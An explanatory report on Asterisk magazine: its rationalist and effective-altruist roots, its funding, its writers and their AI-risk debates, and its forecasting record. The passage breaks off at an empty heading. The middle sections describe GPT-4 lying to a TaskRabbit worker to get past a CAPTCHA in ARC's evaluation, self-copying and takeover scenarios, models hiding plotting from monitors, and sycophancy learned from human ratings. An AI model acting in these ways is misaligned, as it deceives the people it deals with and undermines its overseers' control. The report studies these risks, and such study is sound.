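# Asterisk Magazine's Writers on AI Risk and Forecasting

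## What is Asterisk, and where did its writers come from?

Asterisk is a quarterly magazine of long essays and interviews, published in print and online from the San Francisco Bay Area. Clara Collier has edited it since its launch in 2022. AI is one of its many subjects, which also include global health, economics and the history of science. But many of its contributors have worried for years that AI could end humanity, and the magazine has become one of the places where they argue about this at length, with each other and with outsiders who think the worry is misplaced.

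Most of these contributors come from two overlapping movements. The first is the rationalist community, which formed around blogs whose authors try to reason more accurately. Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps* (2024), traces it to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. One contributor there, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started the forum LessWrong in 2009 and wrote the Sequences, a long series of posts on how to think that became the community's founding text. LessWrong defines one way of reasoning as more rational than another if it more often leads to true beliefs and good decisions. Several of the forum's best writers, including Scott Alexander, soon had their own blogs.

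Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. Some of its members give to global health charities. Others work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI is one of these risks if alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend, proves too hard to finish in time. Wikipedia's *Rationalist community* lists effective altruism and existential risk from AI among the rationalists' common interests.

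### The launch

Collier announced Asterisk on 26 May 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, as a journal of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism". In a typical piece, a superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) might explain the reasoning behind a forecast, or a researcher might discuss a problem in their own work. Collier aimed the journal at the "wider penumbra" of the movement, people who care about improving the world but don't read the Forum. Collier did not want pure philosophy, and also ruled out evangelism for the movement and "inside baseball" about its organisations, though that rule did not last.

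The name Asterisk was meant to suggest risk, stars and pedantry, since an asterisk marks a footnote and people who enjoy checking claims like footnotes. One Forum reader objected that in sport an asterisk marks a record with something wrong with it. Another thought the name fitted well enough, since the magazine intended to print speculative claims and label them as such.

In August 2022 Scott Alexander, by then the best-known rationalist blogger, told his readers that the magazine was "currently headquartered in my spare bedroom" and that its editor was a friend. The first issue came out on 21 November, ten days after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Collier (2022), in *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk*, offered the issue as a distraction to anyone sick of "FTXcourse". In it, the journalist Kelsey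 Piper argued that the premises of *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, do not support its case for putting the far future first. Alexander asked whether wine is fake. AI hardly came up, though Karson Elmgren's history of China's semiconductor industry was related. An issue on AI followed in 2023, and Alexander felt he had to warn his readers that the magazine did not always focus on AI.

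### Money and independence

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on AI safety and is now called Coefficient Giving, made a first grant of $730,000 in January 2022 to "incubate and launch" the magazine, before it was announced. A second grant of $937,231 followed in April 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Both went to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre was the magazine's fiscal sponsor, which meant that it lent the magazine its charitable status and managed salaries and benefits. By the time of the third grant, for $1,134,769, the magazine had its own nonprofit, Obelus (Open Philanthropy, *Obelus — Asterisk*, 2024). The three grants came to about $2.8 million in under two and a half years.

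The foundation categorized the first two grants as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. It was therefore paying to grow a movement, while the editor had ruled out evangelizing for one. The two aims can be compatible. For example, one early reader bought copies of the first issue for two sets of parents, to introduce them to ideas they had never found attractive in a charity evaluator's spreadsheets.

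On Asterisk's *About* page in 2026, the editors list their income as donations, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. They claim "full editorial independence" and promise to disclose the relationship in any story that may mention a funder. That promise doesn't cover stories in which a funder's employee contributes but the funder isn't mentioned. Ajeya Cotra, for example, worked at Open Philanthropy when she debated the speed of AI progress in the magazine in June 2025, a subject that can be discussed without mentioning the foundation. The foundation has also supported the places where many contributors started out. In 2023 it recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, most of it for LessWrong and new projects.

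None of this shows that anyone ever pressured an editor. Editors anxious to please their funders would probably have hesitated to publish Piper's review, or the mostly negative review they ran in 2025 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If the money has an influence, it more likely works through selection, because the funder and editors know the same people and are interested in the same questions. The editors seem aware of the problem. When raising money in 2025 on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, Asterisk's team wrote that Open Philanthropy still paid for most of their programmes, and that they did not want to be "too closely associated with any one organization or perspective".

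### The contributors

Asterisk found its early writers on AI largely through acquaintance. Alexander advertised the first issue as the work of himself, Piper "and other people you might know". The safety researchers and forecasters had often worked at several organisations in the same small community. Daniel Kokotajlo's own biography, reproduced in Reletter's *Asterisk Magazine*, lists an unfinished philosophy doctorate, followed by work at the research group AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and then OpenAI. He quit OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly once AI approached human level, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

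Others came from outside, including Jeffrey Ding, a professor who studies Chinese technology, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and have co-written pieces for the magazine with people who expect the opposite. The range of writers widened again in 2026 with *All Work and No Play*, an issue about jobs. In it, Zilan Qian wrote on Chinese anxiety about AI, David Oks on India's IT workers, and Christine Kozobarich on the societies that AI agents form when people leave them alone.

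| Group | Contributor | Affiliation or background | Piece | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers and journalists | Scott Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | *Through a Glass Darkly*, on AI forecasts | 2023 |
| | Zvi Mowshowitz | Don't Worry About the Vase | Summary of California's AI safety bill | 2024 |
| | Kelsey Piper | Vox, later The Argument | Panel on AI and basic income | 2025 |
| | Clara Collier | Asterisk's editor in chief | Review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 |
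| | Dylan Matthews | Journalist | The inventors of an automated cotton picker, as a parallel to AI | 2026 |
| Safety researchers | Beth Barnes | Alignment Research Center, later METR | *Crash Testing GPT-4* (interview) | 2023 |
| | Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* | 2025 |
| Forecasters | Jonathan Mann | Superforecaster | Predictions about AI | 2023 |
| | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* | 2025 |
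| Outsiders and critics | Jeffrey Ding | George Washington University | *What We Get Wrong About AI and China* (interview) | 2023 |
| | Arvind Narayanan | Princeton | *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* and *Common Ground* | 2025 |
| | Sayash Kapoor | Princeton | *Common Ground* | 2025 |
| | Anton Leicht | Writer on AI policy | How middle powers could fall behind in AI | 2026 |
| | Kevin Munger | Political scientist | AI and the university | 2026 |

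In 2025 the editors also tried to develop new writers. They had noticed that conversations about AI in Bay Area offices were better than anything online, and policy organisations kept asking them to recommend writers, but they usually had nobody to suggest. Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship* offered 15 people a $1,000 stipend and six weeks of remote editing and workshops, from 24 August to 6 October. It was for people who knew some part of the field but did not yet write in public, and each fellow was to finish three blog posts. The mentors were Alexander, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, Dean Ball, then a White House adviser on AI, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Two donors on Manifund covered the $70,000 budget.

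More than 900 people applied, about 60 for each place, which is good evidence that people wanted the training but no evidence that it worked. The fellows, who lived in places from Hawaii to Dubai, planned to write on subjects including law, the military, biosecurity, robotics and China. It is harder to say what they produced. The editors had promised to publish the posts on a new AI site as well as on the fellows' own blogs. About three months after they introduced the cohort, Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows* listed four issues of that site's newsletter, all of them notices from the editors.

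### The magazine on its own scene

Collier's ban on inside baseball was no longer in force by January 2025, when the magazine announced an issue on communities. The issue included Tom Ough's account of how the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk, came to an end. It also included an essay Han had published online in November 2024 about the rationalist blogs.

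Han, a programmer and critic in Palo Alto, had read these blogs since 2015 without joining the community. He liked the early ones because they were odd, thorough and self-critical, and because their writers saw the danger of COVID-19 while most people played it down. He complains that the blogs became a genre, with imitators who overused terms like "updating" and "Bayesian" and cited one another and the same admired books. He also thinks that Yudkowsky never outgrew the lecturing manner of his twenties, and that the community is turning into a fandom, with Alexander as a father figure whose approval everyone wants.

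Han also argues that good arguments seldom change minds by themselves, because settled beliefs resist change, and that fresh wording is one of the few things that can overcome this resistance. Writers who use only their own dialect will therefore fail to persuade the people they most need to. Han relies on his own reading and a handful of posts, so the decline he describes is one attentive reader's impression. His point about persuasion doesn't depend on that decline, and it matters for anyone trying to warn the public about AI. Asterisk published Han again in its January 2026 books issue.

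In August 2025, Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* drew on interviews with ten people with some connection to rationalist groups that went badly wrong. The worst case is the Zizians, a loose circle of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Another group, Leverage Research, set out to build a complete theory of psychology and ended with factions fighting each other through occult rituals.

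Brennan, who is a rationalist, thinks the beliefs of such groups caused most of the damage, whereas scholars often treat the beliefs as a cover for coercion. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency", which can mean breaking rules to reach a goal. The Zizians had a theory of rational choice under which one should always escalate when threatened, and in Brennan's view they applied it. The Sequences add to the danger because they seem to offer readers a way to fix their lives through better thinking, which appeals most to people whose lives are in trouble. AI adds to it too, because being a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless if humanity may soon go extinct. Yet most people can't get a job in AI safety, and some of them attach themselves to any project that seems likely to help.

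Ten interviews, some of them with Brennan's exes and friends, can't establish that rationalists form more such groups than other people. One interviewee suspected that rationalist groups are only more interesting when they go wrong. The comparisons between groups are better evidence. Teams at Leverage with a goal in the outside world, such as launching a cryptocurrency, fared better than teams that spent whole days on each other's psychology. Benton House, an early rationalist group house, had equally grand ideals, but one resident learned to drive and got a first programming job while living there.

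Brennan advises trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it gets, above all when the conclusion is that nothing else matters. Some versions of the case for working on AI risk closely resemble this. Brennan doesn't press the point, and credits rationalists with being among the first to warn about AI.

On the programmers' forum Hacker News, the commenter skrebbel complained that most replies were reflexive jeers that Brennan had already answered. Another commenter, meowface, was not surprised that the only fair treatment of the subject had come from a known rationalist blogger in what was "basically" a rationalist magazine. Hostile readers held those same ties against Brennan, who they thought was straining to find something nice to say.

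The editors no longer introduce Asterisk by its ties to effective altruism. Collier used the phrase "in and around Effective Altruism" in 2022, but in 2026 the editors call it "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area" and don't mention effective altruism in their description. The Bay Area label is itself loose, since the managing editor, Angela Chen, lives in New York. The magazine's subjects have broadened, and the issue on work includes a builder writing about the trades and an essay on the wives of evangelical pastors. The old label may also have become a burden after FTX, though the editors have not given that as a reason. Alexander still called the magazine "EA/rationalist-adjacent" in October 2025, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder the editors name.

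## What did its writers say about the dangers of AI and what to do about them?

Asterisk devoted its third issue, in June 2023, to AI. When the editors began commissioning it that January, they expected their main job to be persuading outsiders to take the danger seriously. By the time they went to press, Britain's prime minister had called AI an existential risk, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had publicly expressed concern. The editors wrote in their introduction to the issue, *Why Worry?* (2023), that their mothers were scared too.

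The editors themselves were worried because AI models had become more capable for a decade as developers trained them with more computing power, and they saw no reason for this to stop at the human level. They thought extrapolating trends, though fallible, was still the most reliable way to predict technology, and the trends pointed to AI that matches or exceeds people within their lifetimes. They said they could be wrong if progress stalled, if AI surpassed people without having any goals of its own, or if politicians and executives were careful about what they handed over to it, but they did not want to count on any of that. They also agreed with critics that the language models of the day fell short of the hype, and no story of certain doom had convinced them. Two years later, Collier made certainty the main issue in her review of a book by the best-known pessimists.

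### Three outlooks on AI safety

In *A Field Guide to AI Safety*, in Asterisk's *03* (2023), Kelsey Piper asks why the leaders of the big AI labs were building AI when they had signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from it should be a global priority. She answers that AI researchers disagree profoundly about what the danger is, so a project that looks suicidal to some of them looks to others like the way to prevent disaster. She estimated that between 100 and 1,000 people were working on alignment. Some of them thought death was nearly certain, while some colleagues working on the same problems put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%.

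The oldest outlook Piper describes is that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. It starts from the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same. Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence has a critical point, whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, and that an AI that passes it will far surpass people almost at once. If so, people can't learn from alignment failures, because they won't notice them until the system is already superhuman. Getting an AI's goals nearly right doesn't help much either, because the goals of its vastly more powerful successor will be further off. Yudkowsky has put the chance of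 extinction at 99%. People who accept his premises see little promise even in their own research, and Piper thinks the premises imply that everyone should stop building powerful AI indefinitely.

Piper herself thinks a weak version of this is very likely, because AI already saves programmers time and so speeds up the development of its successors. She is much less sure that it would happen overnight.

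She associates the second outlook with Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and others at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the issue, and with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They expect AI to improve continuously, even if quickly. Their worry begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method Christiano helped develop. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that get high ratings. It may therefore learn to say what the raters want to hear. Cotra imagines an AI trained by the Catholic Church around 1500, which would get worse ratings for saying that the Earth goes round the sun than for denying it.

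A model with this flaw can still be worth selling, so companies could fill the economy with billions of such systems without solving alignment. The systems might then take control even if none was smarter than a person, for example by buying up most of the land and capital or by helping one country crush its rivals in return for power. But on this view future systems will resemble present ones, so research on present ones is useful. Piper lists the priorities that follow from this view: finding out what models can do, finding out whether they are really aligned, and developing alignment methods that labs will adopt even when they could sell their products without them.

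The third group, the optimists, think that alignment will be easy, or that companies will solve it anyway because a system that makes things up or misbehaves on odd inputs won't sell. They therefore see no point in slowing down. Piper dismisses the claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that his proposal would guarantee aligned systems. She takes the milder form of optimism seriously, as many researchers at the labs do. Against it, she argues that engineers keep finding new loopholes in their models and patching them one by one. Also, if Open Philanthropy's people are right about the training method, a model that seems well behaved may only have learned to seem so.

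Piper found that these disagreements are surprisingly often about subjects other than computers, such as how the economy will respond to weak AI or how easily anyone could improve on bacteria. The question about bacteria matters because an AI that could design organisms superior to natural ones would have a quick route to power.

Without taking a side, Piper concludes that when experts disagree this much, whoever builds advanced AI first shouldn't make the decision for everyone. Nobody would let a plane take off if experts were this divided on whether it would land. The argument is good because it doesn't depend on any one outlook being right. It does assume that waiting does little harm, which is usually true of grounding a plane, but an optimist who expects AI to cure diseases would disagree that it's true of AI. Piper also doesn't say who should decide instead.

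### Testing a model before its release

Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), she explained that the team asked whether a model could plausibly copy itself to another server and earn enough money to keep running there, assuming that nobody tried to stop it. The harm from most technologies is limited because a person has to decide to use them, but that limit doesn't apply to an AI that seeks power and can keep itself running.

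The team looked for the easiest path to a takeover, picked out the hardest steps, and turned those into tasks. Then they watched how GPT-4 failed and asked whether it would have succeeded with better tools. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a person browsed on its instructions. Staff sometimes chose the best of several outputs or corrected something the model had made up. Some help was fair because they wanted an upper bound on what the model could do.

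The results were mixed. GPT-4 quickly understood the complicated arrangement of servers and programs it was running on, which impressed Barnes more after she tried to explain the same arrangement to people. GPT-4 also got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. But it was bad at adapting its knowledge. Its plan for a phishing campaign read like a blog post warning potential victims, and called for sending the email before the fake website existed. Barnes concluded that models could already do many of the basic tasks involved in surviving on their own, and that the scenario was no longer distant science fiction.

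A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of the task), which can reveal abilities that are hidden when a model refuses a task. They also tested early versions, and the one OpenAI released was better in some relevant ways. Even a thorough test goes out of date, because outsiders keep building new tools for a model after its release.

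Robert Long gave a historical reason to expect such underestimates in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* (2023). Twentieth-century behaviorists were so afraid of reading human thoughts into animals that they designed experiments in which complex thinking could hardly show up. Gibbons, for example, have hands that are poor at picking things off the ground, and they seemed unable to use tools until someone hung the tools from a branch. Long thinks that people who dismiss language models as mere predictors of the next word risk making the same mistake. He also warns against overestimating the models, since developers train them to please people and users easily find in them whatever they expect.

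Barnes's tests mainly measured what a model can do and revealed little about what it would choose to do, which was a harder problem. A model capable of destroying civilization might declare that it loves humanity and still behave differently on a prompt nobody had tried, or it might have worked out that such declarations get models deployed. Barnes suggested testing the alignment methods themselves. Researchers would train a model to plot in its hidden reasoning while sounding pleasant in its visible reasoning, then give it to a lab that could see and train only the visible part. If the model still plotted afterwards, nobody should trust the lab's method. A pass would be weaker evidence, because deception that arises by itself may differ from deception that researchers trained into a model.

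Barnes wanted labs to pass an evaluation before training a much larger model, not just before release, because using a dangerous model internally could be almost as risky as releasing it. She also wanted them to scale up in small steps rather than use 100 times the compute at once.

Her group is now METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) introduced her as its co-founder and head of research. METR became known for measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. At the time of a later interview, *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, models could complete tasks that take a human expert an hour about half the time, and the task length they could handle at that success rate had doubled about every seven months. Barnes also pointed out that models reasoned well only when they wrote out their reasoning in English,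 where people could monitor it, and that this might change. If it does, evaluators will lose one of their best ways to catch a model that is hiding something.

### Controlling the chips

Evaluations do little good if a lab can skip them. Avital Balwit, who worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *How We Can Regulate AI* (2023) that governments could enforce evaluation requirements through compute. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, and chips, unlike ideas, can be counted. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced chips, and manufacturers already mark each one with a number that is hard to remove.

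Balwit's scheme begins with a registry of who owns these chips. Anyone with a large number of them would have to declare a big training run in advance, along with its safety measures and planned evaluations. A regulator could check the declaration using an idea from Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard. Chips would store occasional snapshots of their work, which inspectors could compare with the declared plan without seeing the company's secrets. This method still needed research, but governments could immediately require data centers to report large runs and to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Export controls could keep chips out of countries that don't enforce the rules. The United States could impose these controls almost alone, since American companies design nearly all the advanced chips.

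Balwit considered whether a developer could get round this by linking many ordinary computers. She estimated that training GPT-3, a 2020 model, would take 10,000 MacBook Pros about a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, compared with perhaps $4 million to $12 million for the original training. With 600,000 volunteers it might take one night, though nobody could do this yet. She thought intelligence agencies would probably notice a project involving so many people or so much money.

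A more serious limit is that chip rules weaken over time. According to BlueDot Impact's *Primer on AI Chips*, better hardware and algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability every year, so the rules can only delay dangerous models. To keep catching them, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would end up regulating more and more ordinary users. Balwit's scheme also needs standards to enforce, and she admitted these barely existed. Since nobody knew how to train a model that would reliably refuse to do harm, she looked to capability tests like those of ARC Evals.

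Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, offered some evidence that control can work. In *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (2023) he asks why only nine countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s, and after India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more candidates. Since then only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have built one, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building a bomb, whereas the forecasters had assumed that any country able to build one would do so. Allies offered these countries protection, export controls and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme expensive, and a norm against having the bomb took hold.

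Robichaud draws three lessons for AI. Weak early rules can become strong ones, as nuclear rules did over three decades. Regulators need to find the choke point, which for bombs is enriched uranium and plutonium and for AI is probably compute. Norms also matter, because leaders have to choose not to build what they could build.

He acknowledges where the comparison fails. Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor is and which activities can lead to a bomb, while nobody agrees on which AI activities are unsafe. Separating civilian from military uses doesn't help much, because a civilian AI system could be the dangerous one. A later article, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, adds that AI isn't itself a weapon and that its spread is harder to prevent. Robichaud also recounts that the norm against nuclear weapons grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima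 and Nagasaki, and that the rules tightened only after further shocks. The rules did far less to restrain countries that already had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. For anyone worried about a race among a few leading AI labs, this failure to restrain the existing nuclear powers may be the closer parallel.

### Does the case for doom need a fast takeoff?

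Robichaud's first lesson is useless if Yudkowsky is right, because there will be no second chance to improve the rules. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They propose a much stricter version of chip control, under which nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

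In *More Was Possible* (September 2025), Collier agrees that superintelligent AI could be very dangerous but rejects the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that it will certainly kill everyone. She says the argument depends on fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability at most or all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence, and that people almost never solve a hard technical problem without learning from mistakes. Collier replies that this makes failure certain only if today's AI is so different from the superintelligence that studying it teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. She adds that Yudkowsky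 once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent years there.

She also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence only when it suits them. They argue that AI will have alien values because developers grow it through training rather than designing it by hand. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would design it by hand. One might expect models trained on human writing to absorb some human values. And when chatbots have harmed people, the reasons have often been easy to understand. Flattery, for instance, keeps users coming back.

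Max Harms, who works on alignment and wrote the 2016 novel *Crystal Society*, published the main rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), on LessWrong. He argues that the book's case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the story that fills the middle of the book, the AI can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity, and Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose. He argues that three of their claims hold regardless of how fast AI improves: that AI minds are alien, that training can't make them reliably kind, and that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power. He also points out that continuous progress can still be fast.

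Harms then explains the idea of a single shot by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers have learned about spacecraft is relevant, but a miss still kills everyone. Likewise, researchers may learn a lot from a weak AI that tries to take over and fails, but they won't have experience with one strong enough to succeed. The strong AI may also behave differently, because an AI that can't win has no reason to plot.

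Harms was answering an earlier version of the review, in which Collier called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" and wrote of AI "on the other side of FOOM", a slang term for the explosion. The current version contains neither phrase and uses "fast takeoff" in the main argument. It also includes Yudkowsky's denial that he relies on fast takeoff, and Collier's disagreement. The new wording is easier to defend because a sharp jump could come from a new training technique as well as from AI improving itself.

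In the comments below the rebuttal, Collier conceded that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. But she still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She cited the book's story of Sable, an AI that works out how to escape when a company leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Another commenter accused her of misreporting the story. In the book, earlier models had already had similar thoughts, and engineers had given Sable its private way of reasoning, which she had said it developed by itself. A third commenter accepted the correction but thought her point still held, because Sable's thinking does later change in a way that defeats the company's monitoring.

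Collier also put her complaint more clearly than in the review. She would agree that the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is unacceptably high, but the book's title makes a stronger claim. She thinks gradual progress gives people a real chance, though no guarantee. She is right about this, and Harms's asteroid example doesn't help his case, because a single attempt may succeed if the preparation was good. But Harms is right that practice on weak systems isn't a second attempt at the strong one, a difference that Collier's phrase "more than one shot" obscures.

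Their deeper disagreement is about the systems between a weak AI and one that can take over the world. Harms defines the "it" of the title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over, and Collier objects that this assumes too much. She expects a wide range of systems that exceed human experts but still can't defeat humanity alone, because a takeover requires things that intelligence alone can't supply. Biologists told her that creating the engineered organisms in takeover scenarios would take many slow experiments in the real world, which is the issue Piper raised about bacteria. If the range is wide, people and other AI systems will have time to respond when systems within it fail, and the outcome will depend on how well they respond.

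This makes warning signs hard to interpret. If a lab catches one of its models deceiving it, Collier can count that as a lesson learned while mistakes are still survivable, but Harms can reply that developers already see a steady trickle of such warnings and keep building. A better test would be whether safeguards developed for one generation of models still work on the next, more capable one.

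## How have the magazine's AI forecasts held up?

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to adapt their safeguards. In Asterisk's June 2023 issue, Scott Alexander compared three ways of predicting when AI will match people at everything, and Jonathan Mann, a superforecaster, predicted how language models would affect tech jobs by 2025. Official statistics can now settle Mann's question because his date has passed. Events have answered parts of Alexander's question, but it is still open.

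### Asking AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace emailed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The median forecast of the 352 people who answered was the year by which they thought AI was as likely as not to have reached a given milestone. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was at first in awe of them. By his count six milestones had come early and six late, though the dates in his table suggest seven or eight late ones, which hardly changes the picture. The panel's date for a passable high school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right. Only one milestone fell outside the panel's 90% range, because AI still hadn't beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

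Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. Nine milestones came early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% range. The lack of late milestones is weak evidence against the experts, because the earliest median forecast was 2024 and Alexander graded the survey in 2023. The other evidence against them is stronger. A poker program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the 2022 panel expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Perhaps a question about something that had already happened confused people. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the panel had put four to ten years away. The correlation between the order in which the experts expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

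Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that people always put human-level AI about 30 years away. A researcher who has never thought hard about a task may pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something difficult but possible. Someone doing this would predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks prescient and the 2022 forecast looks foolish, though neither took more thought than the other.

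The two surveys, taken six years apart, allow a rough test of whether the researchers had specific dates in mind. If they had only been picking a fixed number of years from the present, their dates would have slipped by six years. If they had specific dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would not have changed. The median slip was three years.

The 2016 panel's median forecast for human-level AI shifted by 77 years depending on how Grace worded the question, which is another reason to doubt that the experts had settled views. When she asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061. It was 2138 when she first took people through particular occupations and then asked when machines could do all of them.

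The experts changed their minds a great deal about mathematics, though. The first panel expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, in 2051, and the second in 2027. For theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, the date moved from 2066 to 2037. AI had met neither milestone when Alexander wrote. As late as February 2026, someone in a comment thread on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, gave proving a difficult problem as an example of the long tasks at which AI was worse than people. By December 2026 AI had met both milestones, at least 25 years before the first panel's date for the Putnam and at least 40 years before its date for theorems. The second panel came close on the Putnam, but its date for theorems was at least 11 years too late.

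### Asking forecasters

Few of Grace's experts seemed ready for hard prediction questions, so Alexander turned to Metaculus, a website where users predict events and gain or lose points based on their accuracy. Its official prediction on each question gives more weight to users with good track records.

Alexander took his figures from *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023), which compares Metaculus with a crude rule based on how often similar questions had turned out "yes". It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the crude rule scored 0.248 and Metaculus 0.160, an improvement of 0.088. On all questions, the scores were 0.247 and 0.122, an improvement of 0.125.

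Alexander gives these gains as 0.88 and 1.25, apparently misplacing the decimal point, and calls the first about half the second, though it is 70% of it. Metaculus did as well on AI questions as someone who gives a 60% chance to everything that later happens and 40% to everything that doesn't. Across all questions, the equivalent figures are 65% and 35%.

That difference is modest and rests on only 64 AI questions. But Grilo also scored the plain community median, which gives no extra weight to users with good records, and its gain on AI questions was less than a third of its gain on all questions. So the typical user seems to have found AI much harder than other subjects. In its own review, Metaculus replied to critics that both of its predictions clearly beat naive baselines on AI, and that its users did better on questions about quantities than on yes-or-no questions.

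The site's long-range forecasts were much less steady. One popular question was when an AI would be able to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test. The crowd's forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then drifted most of the way back, for what Alexander calls "approximately no reason", before dropping again in spring 2022. PaLM, a Google language model, seems to have triggered the second drop, though it mostly confirmed what people already believed about the benefits of more compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that splashy news makes people return to a question and think it through properly, so a forecast can change a lot after an event that provides little information.

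By 2026 the forecasters had competition from AI superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes these as usually ordinary frontier models inside programs that lead them through a long research process. He asked one such system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The forecasts are close, but nobody can check their accuracy until 2040.

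Tournaments give better evidence. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models were already ahead of the average member of the public in October 2025 but still behind superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 against 0.081. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions from early 2026. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, which could easily be luck, though nine of the ten beat every individual bot. A year earlier, the professional team had won by 20 points per question. On this scale, a 20-point lead means the bots gave the true outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 1.25-point lead means about 1% less.

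Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. A near tie between AI and trained people is consistent with their prediction, but also with AI being on its way past the human level. Alexander, who generally disagrees with them, has never found a decisive answer to this argument and expects the matter to be clear within two years.

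### Building a model

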